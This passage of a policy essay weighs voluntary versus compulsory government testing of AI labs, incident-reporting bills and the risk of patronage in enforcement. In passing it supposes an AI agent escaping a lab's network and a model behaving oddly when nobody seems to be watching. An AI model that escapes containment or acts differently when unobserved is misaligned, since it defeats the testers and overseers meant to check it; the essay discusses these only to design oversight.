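A law giving testers a right to enter would close the largest gap, because a lab could no longer refuse a visit it feared. The government also wouldn't have to pay for access. Help worth $30 million to one lab might cost the government about as much, which is three times CAISI's yearly budget. If Congress passed one of the bills that would require testing, and it covered labs without revenue, most of this bargaining would be unnecessary.

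Compulsory testing doesn't rule out patronage, though. The EPA and OSHA both had the power to inspect companies, and they rewarded some by exempting them. A government that could test any AI lab could excuse its friends and test its critics every month. After the way the Pentagon treated Anthropic, a lab would be right to worry about this. Published triggers for testing and an independent tester would matter more under a compulsory system than under a voluntary one, because the lab couldn't leave.

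OSHA's exemption lets inspectors back in after a death or serious injury, a feature worth copying. A law could leave routine tests to voluntary agreements and give testers a right of entry only after an accident, such as an agent escaping from the lab's network. Testers would arrive too late to prevent that accident, but the lab would have a reason to keep its agents contained. The law might also be easier to pass than one requiring regular tests of every lab.

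The government would first have to hear about the accident. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes two federal bills from 2026 that would help. The FRONTIER Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and say whether they were linked to a model's use inside the company. Developers would also have to send the Commerce Department regular confidential summaries of the risks from such use. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require a report when an internal model had shown, unprompted, that it could materially speed up AI research. Such a report would be a better trigger for a visit than a count of training operations, because it depends on what the model can do.

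Fist and colleagues want Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage these risks. But they oppose legal requirements to publish the science behind AI progress, and warn against creating a regulator that someone is likely to misuse, for instance to concentrate power in a few companies. Such misuse could hurt a small lab like SSI, because it has no lobbyists to match OpenAI's. SSI might prefer a law that required only reports to one that gave officials access to the lab.

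Coglianese and Nash point out that even rules many companies break reach far more companies than the voluntary programmes did. But in AI, perhaps a dozen labs matter. If eleven volunteer, a law adds only one, though it could be the lab with the most dangerous model.

However, a law can't easily make people helpful. It could require SSI to give testers a workspace and its latest model, but it would have more trouble making the few employees who know the model's quirks mention that it behaves oddly when nobody seems to be watching. A lab under compulsion might tell its staff to answer only the questions testers asked, while a lab that wanted its next instalment might tell them to cooperate.
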